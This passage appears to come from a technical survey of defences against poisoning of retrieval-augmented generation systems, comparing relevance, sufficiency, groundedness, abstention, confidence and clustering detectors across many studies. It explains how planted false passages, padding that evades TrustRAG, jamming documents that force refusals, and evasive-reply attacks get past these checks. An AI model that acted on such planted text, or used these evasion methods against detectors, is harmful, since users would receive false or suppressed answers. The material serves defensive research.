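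The evidence on the strongest current models is indirect, because *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus and Haiku as judges of answers, not of relevance. When the researchers inserted a note aimed at the evaluator, Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it took the note as evidence against the response. On 80 hand-written pairs designed to exploit known biases of model judges, GPT-5.6 and Opus were right 96–98% of the time. But GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept only 9% of its verdicts when the researchers rewrote the text in an angry tone without changing its content. Newer judges therefore seem much better at spotting crude manipulation, but a text's style can still sway them.

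A stronger judge might also recognise a false claim from its own training. Alaofi and colleagues instructed the model in one of their prompts to draw on its internal knowledge when assessing relevance. This could well work for a question like the one about OpenAI's chief executive, and it would be an advantage over a similarity score. It can't help much with a company's internal policies or last week's news, which are common reasons for building a RAG system. The three relevance studies don't show how large the advantage is, because they inserted questions, instructions and irrelevant text but no false answers.

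### Sufficiency

Joren and colleagues propose a sufficiency test that is stricter than a relevance test, but it checks only whether the context supports a plausible answer, not whether that answer is true. For example, if the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", a single chunk stating that Tim Cook became OpenAI's chief executive last year fully meets their definition. Cook is a person, which is the right kind of answer, and the chunk names him explicitly.

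If the retriever had returned only the honest chunk about Tim Cook and Apple, the correct verdict would have been "insufficient" and the system would have declined to answer. Adding the planted chunk changes the correct verdict to "sufficient". A planted chunk also turns a refusal into a false answer when a system applies a relevance threshold to an uncovered question, but with a sufficiency judge this happens even if the judge is perfect.

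Joren and colleagues found a harmless version of this in ordinary benchmarks. In some cases their rater classified the context as sufficient, but the model's answer was still marked wrong because the source differed from the benchmark's answer key.

The rule that contradictory context is insufficient offers some protection on covered questions. If one chunk names Altman, another names Cook, and nothing shows which is right, the result should be a refusal. But the planted chunk in the example says that Cook took over last year. A reader who believes it will treat the Altman chunk as out of date, which removes the contradiction and makes the context sufficient again.

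The protection also depends on the rater receiving both chunks in the same input. For their experiments with a working gate, Joren and colleagues replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro with FLAMe, a cheaper model that matched human labels 88% of the time, compared with Gemini's 93%. FLAMe accepts only short inputs, so they split the context into 1,600-token pieces and called the whole context sufficient if any piece was. If the two names fall into different pieces, neither piece contains a contradiction and each is sufficient alone. Five 100-word chunks would normally fit into one piece, so this matters mainly for systems that retrieve longer passages.

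That gate combines the sufficiency label with the answering model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and declines if the combined score is too low, so it can still answer when the context is insufficient. On ordinary questions this usually worked at least as well as the confidence estimate alone, and for one model on HotpotQA it raised accuracy by more than ten points on the highest-scoring questions. A clear, confidently worded planted passage would raise the sufficiency signal and probably the confidence estimate, so combining them may not help against poisoned text.

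Smaller models can be nearly as accurate. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) trained small text classifiers to predict whether a document supports answering a question. They call this groundedness, but the check runs before an answer exists, so it is closer to a sufficiency test. On SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, their best classifier was 90.2% accurate and GPT-4o was 95.5% accurate, but the classifiers cost up to 1,000 times less to run. They tested only clean text and didn't test contexts made up of several documents. They also warn that a context with contradictory but relevant statements could pass undetected.

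### Corrective RAG

Corrective RAG, a design from 2024, gives its judge more to decide than whether to answer. A small trained model, the retrieval evaluator, scores how relevant each retrieved document is to the question, and the system compares the scores with two cutoffs:

- If at least one document scores above the upper cutoff, the system answers from the retrieved documents, after dropping the parts that seem irrelevant.
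- If every document scores below the lower cutoff, it discards them all and searches the web instead.
- Otherwise, it uses both sources.

The first rule depends only on the highest score. So, as with a relevance threshold, a planted document can only move the system towards answering from its own collection and away from web search, unless it pushes a better document out of the retrieved set.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the evaluator scores documents from 0 to 1 with cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.7, and that the best clean document for a question the corpus doesn't cover scores 0.2. The system would search the web and might find the right answer. If a planted document scores 0.8, the system skips that search and answers from the poison. Removing irrelevant parts of the document doesn't help much, because the false claim is the part that addresses the question. If the planted document scored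 0.5 instead, the system would also search the web, and the answering model would probably see some genuine evidence alongside the false claim. How well this design protects against poison therefore depends on how the evaluator scores fluent false passages.

The abbreviation CRAG, which many people use for Corrective RAG, has caused some confusion. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use "CRAG-AS" and "CRAG-AK" for two versions of CorruptRAG, the single-document attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks*. The benchmark's success rates of 89% and 88% for these on Natural Questions describe an attack on an ordinary RAG system. They say nothing about how well Corrective RAG's evaluator copes with poison. (CRAG is also the name of an unrelated question-answering benchmark.)

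### Groundedness

A groundedness check runs after the model has written its answer. The usual method is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Here each retrieved chunk $c_i$ serves in turn as the premise, and the answer $a$ is the hypothesis. A simple version takes the best support that any chunk gives,

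$$G(a)=\max_i P(c_i \text{ entails } a),$$

and withholds the answer if $G(a)$ is too low.

If the model answers "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" because a planted chunk contains that claim, the chunk entails the answer almost perfectly and $G(a)$ is close to 1. The check is useful instead when the model makes up a claim that none of the chunks supports. It might also catch some prompt injections, because a planted instruction to answer "Yes" may change the answer without containing any statement that supports it.

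Entailment can look like a better defence in research than it would be in deployment. When Joren and colleagues compared an entailment model with their sufficiency rater, they used the benchmark's correct answer as the hypothesis. A context containing only the Tim Cook chunk would fail that test because it doesn't entail "Sam Altman". A deployed system doesn't have the correct answer, so it has to test the model's own answer, which the poisoned text has already influenced.

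In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured how well entailment detects poisoning. They built an evaluation agent, software that runs alongside a RAG system and rates how far to trust each response. The main test used 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions once with a clean collection and once with 30% of the documents altered, which gave 85 clean cases and 15 poisoned ones.

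Used alone, the entailment score caught none of the 15 poisoned cases. Giri and colleagues report no false positives, but their reported accuracy of 84% implies one, because missing only the 15 poisoned cases would give 85%. Either way, the score did no better than trusting every case. With so few poisoned cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 20%.

Part of the reason is that the agent doesn't count contradictions against an answer. An unpoisoned chunk naming Altman should count against the answer "Tim Cook", but the classifier gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to off-topic text, so using that score would have penalised harmless chunks. Giri and colleagues therefore based the factuality score only on chunks that showed some entailment. That was reasonable given the classifier, but it means the score includes the poisoned chunk's support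 for "Tim Cook" and leaves out the contradiction from the chunk naming Altman.

The agent combines three signals into a trust score,

$$T=0.40\,F+0.35\,C+0.25\,(1-P),$$

where $F$ is the entailment score, $C$ measures agreement among the retrieved documents and $P$ is the output of a separate poison detector. It flags a response if $T$ falls below 0.5, and reduces $T$ further when $P$ exceeds 0.70. One of the attacks replaced a name or number in a document and changed nothing else, and $P$ stayed near 0.32. If the model copies the altered fact, so that $F$ is 0.95, and the documents mostly agree, with $C$ at 0.90 (both values invented), then $T$ is 0.87 and the agent trusts the response. In this formula the entailment score adds to the trust in an answer copied from poison.

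The full agent caught 40% of the poisoned cases in the main test, which mixed four kinds of alteration, without flagging any clean ones. It caught every planted instruction when Giri and colleagues tested those separately, but none of the documents with a swapped name or number. (They counted an altered document as missed even if the retriever never returned it, so the agent's detection rate on what it actually saw may be higher.)

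The entailment score also depended on how the answering model phrased its answers. Openings such as "Based on the provided context" lowered the score even when the answer was correct. With Qwen 3.5 35B, which tends to hedge, the agent wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean cases. An operator who changed the answering model would have to set the cutoff again.

### Judges inside a complete system

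Estimating how much a judge would reduce attack success requires knowing what share of retrieved poisoned chunks the judge admits. Alaofi and colleagues didn't run their altered passages through a retriever, which would never have returned many of the nonsense ones. Tamber and Lin came closer by comparing the altered passages that a retriever ranked first, those that a reranker ranked first and those that GPT-4o scored as perfect. For inserted sentences, the three groups overlapped considerably, so one passage can get past all three stages. But they didn't give these passages to an answering model. Giri and colleagues did have a model write answers, but they didn't measure how often it adopted the false claim.

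Zhang, Xin and colleagues measured final answers in six RAG designs that are more elaborate than a basic system, including some that decide whether to retrieve at all or retrieve repeatedly. Poison written for a basic system often worked on these too. It succeeded much less often in designs that adapt their retrieval to the question, which they attribute to some questions not reliably triggering retrieval. In those cases the poison fails because the system never fetches it, not because a model judges the retrieved text and rejects it.

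## Experiments on telling the answering model to abstain

Zou and colleagues told the answering model to decline when the passages didn't contain the answer, and their attack still succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions. This success rate doesn't show whether the model ignored the instruction, or followed it but accepted the poisoned passages as an adequate answer. To find out, researchers would need to ask a model the same questions twice, once with no evidence and once with false evidence.

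### One question, four contexts

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, did this with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It has 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, and up to four contexts of five passages for each question:

| Context | Passages | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five places filled with passages known to support the answer, repeated as needed | Answer |
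| Degraded | Three such places and two similar passages without the answer | Answer |
| Missing | Five similar passages without the answer | Decline |
| Misleading | One correct passage edited to support a wrong answer, and four without the answer | Decline |

A program makes the edit by replacing the correct answer with something of the same kind, such as another person or a different year. In one passage, it changes the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer but keeps everything else, including the singer's birthplace. The program found a clean replacement for 202 of the Natural Questions and 330 of the HotpotQA questions, and the comparison of missing with misleading evidence uses only those.

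The misleading context is the worst case for a relevance threshold, in which the corpus does not cover the question and no legitimate passage contradicts the one poisoned chunk.

Setiawan tested three small models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card. The table compares five policies. The first three columns give the share of questions answered, averaged over the models and benchmarks. The last column gives the share of correct answers lost, meaning questions that a model got right with supportive evidence under the plain instruction but declined under that row's policy.

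| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Decline if the context is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | – |
| Reason about sufficiency, then decide | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare the answer with the model's memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check the passages against the model's memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

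The plain instruction worked as intended when evidence was missing, and no model answered more than 3% of questions on either benchmark. When the evidence was misleading, the models answered 41.6% of questions, from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted entity and only 3% were correct.

So the models followed the instruction to check whether the context contained enough information to answer. The edited passage did contain enough, but the answer it supported was wrong. Having the models reason about sufficiency first helped little, presumably for the same reason. With degraded evidence, it raised the share of correct answers lost from 8.7% to 11.5%.

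Multiplying the answer rate by the share of answers that repeat the planted entity gives something close to an attack success rate. For Natural Questions, Setiawan's figures work out as follows:

| Policy | Phi | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 53% | 53% | 56% |
| Decline if the context is insufficient | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Reason about sufficiency, then decide | 17% | 50% | 50% |
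| Compare the answer with the model's memory | 21% | 10% | 3% |
| Check the passages against the model's memory | 22% | 14% | 5% |

The plain instruction prevented at most about one in ten planted answers for Qwen and Llama. It prevented more of them for Phi, but it also made Phi abstain more often overall. With the instruction, Phi answered only 56% of the questions from Natural Questions when the evidence was good, while the other two models answered about 90%.

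The models gave the planted answer much less often on HotpotQA, for between 7% and 15% of questions under the plain instruction. Setiawan suggests that changing one name breaks the chain of facts these questions depend on, and that the models may detect the break. Another, simpler reason is probably that a HotpotQA question needs two passages and the misleading context holds only one, so even the false answer lacks part of its support. An attacker who wrote a self-contained passage would not have this problem.

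Setiawan checked 200 of the edits by hand and judged 13% to be broken, including one that named a brewery as Indonesia's opponent in a war. Excluding the broken edits raised the average answer rate under misleading evidence by about one percentage point, so more carefully written false passages would probably lead to slightly more answers.

### Checking an answer against the model's memory

The two policies at the bottom of the tables bring in what the model learned in training. Setiawan offers them as diagnostic tests and not as defences to deploy. The model first answers from the passages under the plain instruction, and then answers the same question with no passages at all. If it has no answer from memory, or rates its confidence below 50 out of 100, the answer from the passages stands. Otherwise the system compares the two answers by their overlap in words,

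$$F_1=\frac{2c}{m+n},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the answers and $c$ is the number of words they share. The system declines if $F_1$ is below 0.8. "Anne Archer" from the passage and "Tami Lynn" from memory have an overlap of 0, so the system would decline. But "Barack Obama" and "Obama" score only 0.67, so it would decline there too, although the answers agree.

This comparison cut the answer rate with misleading evidence from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the models' correct answers with supportive evidence. Llama then answered only 25% of Natural Questions with supportive evidence, and Qwen only 18%. A looser cutoff of 0.2 would have been a somewhat better tradeoff, with the models answering 16.9% of questions with misleading evidence and 46.3% with supportive evidence.

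The check throws away right answers mostly because the models' memory is poor. They answered only 12% of the questions correctly without passages, and when memory is wrong and the passage is right, the check rejects the right answer. This is the normal case in RAG, since people build these systems for questions the model can't answer unaided. The confidence cutoff did little to help, because the models rated their confidence at 91 out of 100 on average when they answered from memory. On HotpotQA, Phi gave no answer from memory to 95% of the questions, so the check had nothing to compare for those questions and barely changed Phi's behaviour.

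The memory comparison would look excellent in an evaluation that reported only attack success. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* raises this problem for the whole field. Under the usual definition, a refusal counts as a failed attack, so a defence that refuses most questions has an attack success rate near zero. One defence tested in the paper met its target by refusing most questions, and lost 58 to 74 points of accuracy on clean data. The paper proposes reporting the share of questions answered and the accuracy over all questions alongside the attack success rate.

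The other check uses entailment instead of comparing words. The system declines to answer if a separate classifier finds that any retrieved passage contradicts the model's answer from memory. This kept more correct answers than comparing words did, with a similar answer rate when the evidence was misleading.

But the check fails when the model's memory contains the same error as the planted passage. The classifier then finds no contradiction, and the model gives the false answer with apparent support from two sources. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 15 of the 202 misleading questions under this check. None of the answers was correct, and ten repeated the planted entity. Setiawan attributes these failures to shared errors, though some of the 15 may have passed because Llama had no confident answer from memory. The program chose most replacement names from a pool, so they would match the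 model's mistake only by chance. A planted claim that repeats a common misconception would match it more often.

Setiawan then reran the entailment check on Llama and Natural Questions with the benchmark's correct answer in place of memory. The share of correct answers lost with supportive evidence fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the answer rate under misleading evidence stayed at about 7%. The method therefore works well with a reliable answer to check against, at least when all the honest passages are good, but a deployed system lacks such an answer.

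### Refusing while repeating the false claim

Both checks count a refusal as a sign that the system handled the misleading passage correctly. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B three retrieved passages per question and told it to answer only from the context or say "Not enough information". A program altered names, numbers or negations in the passages after retrieval, so the study measures only how the model responds to false text it has been given.

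| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating the false value | Answers that decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The model abstained more often as the number of altered passages rose, and it repeated the false value less often with three altered passages than with two. These trends don't establish that the model detected the tampering, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false value also declined to answer, quoting the altered fact and then reporting that the context was insufficient. A grader that searches for the false value would count such an answer as a successful attack, and one that searches for refusals would count it as a failed attack, though the user sees the false claim in both cases.

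Fasolino also gave the model three true passages on unrelated subjects. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly when given no passages. Abstention therefore can't serve as a warning of poisoning, because ordinary retrieval failures cause it even more reliably than poisoning does.

The rows of the table don't contain the same mix of questions, because the program could only alter a passage if it found a suitable name, number or verb in it. The model declined in 31.3% of the table's runs with no altered passages, but in only 12.2% of a separate set of runs that covered every question with clean passages. The unaltered row probably contains more questions with poor evidence, so the real rise in abstention may be larger than the table shows. The study has only 37 distinct questions, and it replaces an earlier version in which a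 programming error had put one altered passage into the clean baseline.

Fasolino's altered passages could also contradict one another, because the program edited each one independently. That may explain some of the refusals. Setiawan's benchmark had one false passage and nothing to contradict it, and the models answered far more often than when evidence was missing.

### Larger models

These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and Setiawan states that larger ones remain untested on the benchmark.

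Pereira and colleagues used two larger open models from 2025 in their 432 configurations, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout. They classed each response as an abstention, a correct answer or a successful attack, so a change in one has to show up in the others:

| Change | Abstention | Correct answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | −8.0 points | −8.8 | +16.9 |
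| Graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | +7.8 | +6.5 | −14.3 |
| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −2.5 | +9.8 | −7.3 |

The model that abstained less was also easier to fool, but its lower abstention rate accounts for only about half of the difference in attack success. The other half came from questions that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly. The dense retriever reduced attack success even though the models abstained slightly less with it, because better evidence led to more correct answers. Retrieving five chunks instead of two lowered abstention by 5.4 points, because more text gives the model more reason to answer, whether or not the extra text is poisoned.

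*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested commercial models from 2025, partly on tasks with contradictory evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the inconsistency and declined to answer on every such task, while many models relied on one source without checking it against the others. A strong model can therefore do what Setiawan's small models could not, provided that an honest passage contradicts the false one. Sonnet 4 also declined 26% of the questions it should have answered, the highest rate of any model tested, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

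An operator can also tell the model to use its own judgement instead of declining, which Su and colleagues call sceptical prompting. They instructed the model to choose the answer it thought was correct if the context seemed wrong or misleading. With one planted passage in the context, this generally improved answers from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but sometimes made GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 worse. For the stronger models, the benefit grew as the share of planted passages rose. Every model still did better with no passages than with the planted one, with either prompt.

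That last comparison shows how much the method depends on what the model already knows. Su and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions, many of which a large model can answer unaided, so the method would probably help less with private or recent facts. The models they used are now at least two years old. *MisleadQA* (October 2026), a benchmark of how models fail under misleading context, cites Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and may provide some of the missing results on current models.

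### Poisoned context and the model's confidence

Some gates decline when the answering model seems unsure. The usual assumption is that false or conflicting evidence makes a model less certain, so that a confidence cutoff would catch some poison. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer,

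$$P_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},X),$$

where $y_t$ is the *t*-th of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) and $X$ is the retrieved text. Their questions came from 2Wiki, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles. When two of the five retrieved documents were poisoned in the *PoisonedRAG* style, average confidence was higher than with five clean documents and varied less from question to question.

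Suppose that a model gives the three tokens of one answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and those of another 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. The averages are 0.70 and 0.94. If the first answer rests on honest passages that only hint at it and the other on a planted passage that states it outright, a gate that requires 0.80 withholds the honest answer and releases the poisoned one. (The numbers are invented.)

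Ren and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and found that answers from poisoned context resembled one another more than answers from clean context did. A gate that checks for disagreement between repeated answers would therefore also tend to let through poisoned answers more often than clean ones.

The choice of questions may partly explain this. An ordinary retriever often misses one of the articles that a 2Wiki question needs, so the clean context may not contain enough information to answer it, while the poisoned documents contain a direct answer. On simple questions with a good honest passage, clean answers might be just as confident. The finding is also based on averages for one small model, and Ren and colleagues didn't measure how many poisoned answers a given confidence cutoff would let through. It still makes confidence a poor gate against poison, since a cutoff would probably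 do the most harm where there is little honest evidence.

### Planted text that makes the system decline

An attacker may want the system to give no answer rather than a false one. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this attack jamming, and its examples include a business owner hiding bad reviews and an employee hiding customer complaints. A single planted document makes the system refuse to answer a question the attacker has chosen, even though the legitimate passages that answer it are usually still in the context. The retriever returned the planted document for over 97% of targeted questions and never for unrelated ones.

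A refusal is harder to notice than a false answer, because nobody can fact-check it and systems often refuse for innocent reasons. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be more vulnerable to jamming. They point out that such models are more inclined to refuse, which the attack exploits. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a related weakness, in which harmful text in the retrieved passages leads safety-trained models to refuse harmless questions.

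Adding a chunk can't turn an answer into a refusal under a plain relevance threshold, but it can under a rule based on the chunks' content. Suppose the system declines whenever $m$ or more of its five chunks contradict the draft answer. With $m=1$, one planted chunk naming Tim Cook can stop the system from saying that Sam Altman runs OpenAI. This helps an attacker who wants a refusal, even though it doesn't produce the false answer. With $m=3$, the attacker needs three planted chunks to cause a refusal, but two honest chunks naming Altman can't stop a false answer supported by three planted ones. Lowering $m$ therefore makes false answers easier to block but lets an attacker suppress true ones with fewer chunks.

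The entailment check in Setiawan's benchmark uses $m=1$, and ordinary passages triggered it. In the rerun with the correct answer in place of memory, the check discarded 1.1% of correct answers when all five passages were supportive and 58.3% when two of the five were unpoisoned passages that lacked the answer. Setiawan suspects that the classifier treats some passages on the same subject as contradictions. If harmless text can trigger the check, an attacker would need little effort to do the same.

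However, the instruction in the prompt doesn't always cause the refusal. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack that makes systems refuse by triggering the models' safety training. In 212 cases the attacked system replied "I don't know", as its prompt instructed it to do when it lacked information. When the researchers deleted that instruction and changed nothing else, 206 of the 212 replies became explicit refusals. The instruction had affected the wording of the reply but usually not the decision to refuse, so removing it would not have protected the system. Rules that count contradictions work differently and could still make refusals easier to cause.

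A system can also fail without refusing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied planted documents that lead a model to write a fluent, on-topic reply that never commits to an answer. With one such document per question, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B gave evasive replies to 80–98% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Retrieving up to ten passages instead of four did not reduce the effect. Both models are old and small. A language model scored the replies, though a check by human raters supported its scoring.

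Operators who count refusals would see little of this. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues scored about 14% of the Llama 2 models' replies in the range of outright refusals on the hardest benchmark, and less than 2% on the others. A standard refusal classifier flagged almost none. To a user, an evasive reply looks like the reply a careful system should give when its sources really do disagree.

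## Comparative tests of detectors that look beyond relevance

A false passage about who runs OpenAI can match the question as well as a true one, so a detector needs a signal other than relevance to tell them apart. Researchers have tried a passage's fluency, its distance from the rest of the collection, its similarity to other retrieved passages, its disagreement with them, and its source. Each signal works only if certain assumptions about the attacker or the collection hold.

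### What each signal assumes

A perplexity filter, one of RAGuard's tests, removes passages to which a language model assigns too low a probability. (If every token in a text had a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20.) The filter relies on poison reading less naturally than clean text. Text tuned token by token against a retriever often does, but there is little reason to expect this of fluent prose written by a language model.

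Distance methods compare a document's embedding with those of known clean documents. One of them, Directional Relative Shift (DRS), finds the directions in which clean embeddings barely vary and flags documents that deviate along them. Suppose clean embeddings have two numbers, the first between −5 and 5 and the second between −0.1 and 0.1. DRS would flag a document at (1, 1) but not one at (4, 0.1), even though the first is closer to the centre. DRS relies on poisoned documents having unusual embeddings, but a fluent poisoned passage on a common subject may not have one.

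Clustering methods look for retrieved passages that resemble one another, since an attacker who plants five passages for one question often writes five versions of the same text. The first stage of TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages with the k-means clustering algorithm and removes those whose similarity exceeds fixed cutoffs. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which is designed to run without extra calls to a language model. It estimates the number of poisoned passages, $N$, then removes $N$ passages.

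For questions that a single passage can answer, RAGDefender splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and sets $N$ to the size of one of them. It uses the larger cluster if more than half of the passages share most of the set's key terms, and the smaller one otherwise. It then lists the most similar pairs of passages, where the number of pairs is

$$N_{\text{pairs}}=\max\left(1,\binom{N}{2}\right),$$

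and removes the $N$ passages that figure most in those pairs. With $N=5$ it lists ten pairs, which is the number of pairs that five near-copies would form.

RAGDefender can fail when there is only one poisoned passage, because that passage has no near-copies. If the method correctly estimates $N=1$, it considers only the most similar pair. That pair could easily be two clean chunks that both name Sam Altman, in which case the filter drops one of them and keeps the poison. This version of the filter also removes something even when no passage is poisoned, because neither cluster can be empty and $N$ is therefore always at least 1.

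ReliabilityRAG checks for contradictions instead. A classifier compares the retrieved documents in pairs, and the system keeps the largest set in which no two documents contradict each other. If two documents name Altman, one names Tim Cook and two are about something else, the largest such set leaves out the Cook document. If three name Cook and one names Altman, it leaves out the Altman document. The method therefore relies on honest documents outnumbering poisoned ones among those that address the question.

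RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a poisoned passage can't change how the model reads the others. Its guarantee holds only if the number of poisoned passages stays within a fixed limit. Like ReliabilityRAG, it treats agreement between passages as evidence that they are right, whereas the clustering methods treat very close agreement as evidence of copying. To get past both kinds of defence, an attacker would need several passages that make the same claim in different words.

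### Results on the same poisoned passages

Kumar and Sahaym ran most of these methods on the same retrieved documents they had used for RAGuard, with five poisoned passages planted per question. They left out RobustRAG because it has no step for keeping or removing individual documents. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate, in percent.

| Method | Natural Questions | Same, without the copied question | Medical | Financial | Legal |
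|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100 / 0.5 | 100 / 0.5 | 6.2 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.5 | 55.1 / 0.0 |
| Distance (DRS) | 85.4 / 15.4 | 93.0 / 16.4 | 70.0 / 3.5 | 83.3 / 9.4 | 81.6 / 12.8 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0 / 14.9 | 7.0 / 15.3 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 66.5 | 0.4 / 14.7 |
| RAGDefender | 4.5 / 2.5 | 17.2 / 11.7 | 0.0 / 5.5 | 8.1 / 11.9 | 33.9 / 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 93.5 / 45.8 | 86.6 / 38.8 | 100 / 18.5 | 96.1 / 53.2 | 79.3 / 50.7 |

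The two clustering methods did far better than the others, and removing the copied question hurt them much less than it hurt RAGuard. Both results are expected when every question has five similar planted passages. TrustRAG's low miss rate on the financial collection means little because it also removed two thirds of the clean passages there. Financial documents probably repeat much standard wording, which makes clean passages look like copies of each other.

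The contradiction method removed clean text at a high rate and left nearly all the poisoned text. On Natural Questions, about half of the ten candidates were poisoned passages that agreed with one another, so they often formed the largest consistent set. This is a harsh test of a method that assumes most passages are clean. The method tested was also a re-implementation in the style of ReliabilityRAG, and it doesn't seem to include the published system's signals of each document's reliability.

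Perplexity detected the poisoned medical passages but none of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions. A template generated the medical passages and a language model wrote the Natural Questions ones, so the medical result mainly shows that the template produced awkward prose.

Every question in this comparison was an attack target, so the false-positive rates don't cover ordinary questions. If none of ten candidate passages were poisoned, the clustering version of RAGDefender would still have to remove at least one, a false-positive rate of at least 10%.

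### Padding the copies

Kumar and Sahaym also ran these methods on the padded medical poison that had evaded their own scorer. The miss rates and false-positive rates, again in percent, were:

| Method | Unpadded | Padded with shuffled words | Padded with clean prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 36.1 / 0.3 |
| Distance (DRS) | 70.0 / 3.5 | 99.0 / 3.8 | 98.8 / 3.5 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0 / 1.4 | 82.7 / 1.3 | 78.1 / 1.7 |
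| RAGDefender | 0.0 / 5.5 | 15.1 / 36.4 | 40.5 / 59.9 |

TrustRAG caught all of the poisoned text before it was padded but missed 82.7% of it afterward. TrustRAG doesn't measure length directly, so the padding probably worked by making the five passages less alike. RAGDefender still caught most of the poisoned text, but only by also removing a large share of the clean text.

The perplexity filter caught all of the medical poison padded with shuffled words but missed 36.1% of the poison padded with clean prose. An operator running both the filter and TrustRAG would therefore have missed at most 36.1% in either test. On Natural Questions, the pair would do no better than TrustRAG alone, because the perplexity filter caught nothing there.

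TrustRAG's failure also depended on the collection. On legal text, padding with shuffled words raised its miss rate only from 0.4% to 3.8%. The legal poison was already about twice as long as the medical poison, so padding may have diluted it less.

### When poison fills the top five

Kumar and Sahaym also ran the developers' code for TrustRAG and RAGDefender on the Natural Questions passages. When the filters received only the retriever's top five passages, with the copied question left in, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99% of the poison and returned an empty context for 84 questions. With no context, the system must decline or answer from the model's memory, so the attacker may have turned a correct answer into a refusal.

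RAGDefender removed 71% of the poison in the same test and left an average of 1.37 poisoned passages per question. Some of the poison remained because neither of RAGDefender's two clusters can be empty, so it always keeps at least one of the five passages, even when all five are poisoned. Kim and colleagues assume that the retriever always returns at least one clean passage.

Under that assumption, their own results are much better. With four poisoned passages for every clean one, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate against Google's Gemini on Natural Questions from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG cut it only to 69%. That ratio favours RAGDefender, which looks for copies, over RobustRAG, which relies on most passages being clean. A test with one poisoned passage and four clean ones would favour RobustRAG.

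Kumar and Sahaym also ran the single-document attack CorruptRAG. In their reply to reviewers, they write that which class of defence works best depends on the number of planted documents. Their published comparison of all the methods covers only the five-passage attack, so the low miss rates for clustering shouldn't be applied to single-document attacks.

### Fluent poison and honest evidence

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks fact-checking systems, which retrieve passages about a claim and label the claim supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The attack counts as successful only if it changes "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse. An attacking model writes passages of up to 50 words, many of which imitate news reports or official statements, and revises them until they change the verdict of a stand-in fact-checker that also has genuine evidence.

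To test a perplexity filter, Wu and colleagues mixed one such poisoned passage with the nine most relevant clean passages for each of 100 claims per dataset. The AUROC was 0.23, well below chance. At the cutoff they describe, the filter flagged more than 60% of the clean passages and less than 20% of the poisoned ones. The poisoned text was usually more predictable than the clean text, probably because a language model had written it.

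Reversing the rule, so that the filter removes the most predictable text, would give an AUROC of 0.77 on the same data. But the reversed filter would also penalise clear writing, and an attacker could get past it by writing less smoothly. The result is also hard to reproduce, because Wu and colleagues name the tokenizer they used but not the language model that supplied the probabilities. They also tried FakeWatch, a classifier trained on real and fake news, which labelled nearly all the poisoned passages as real.

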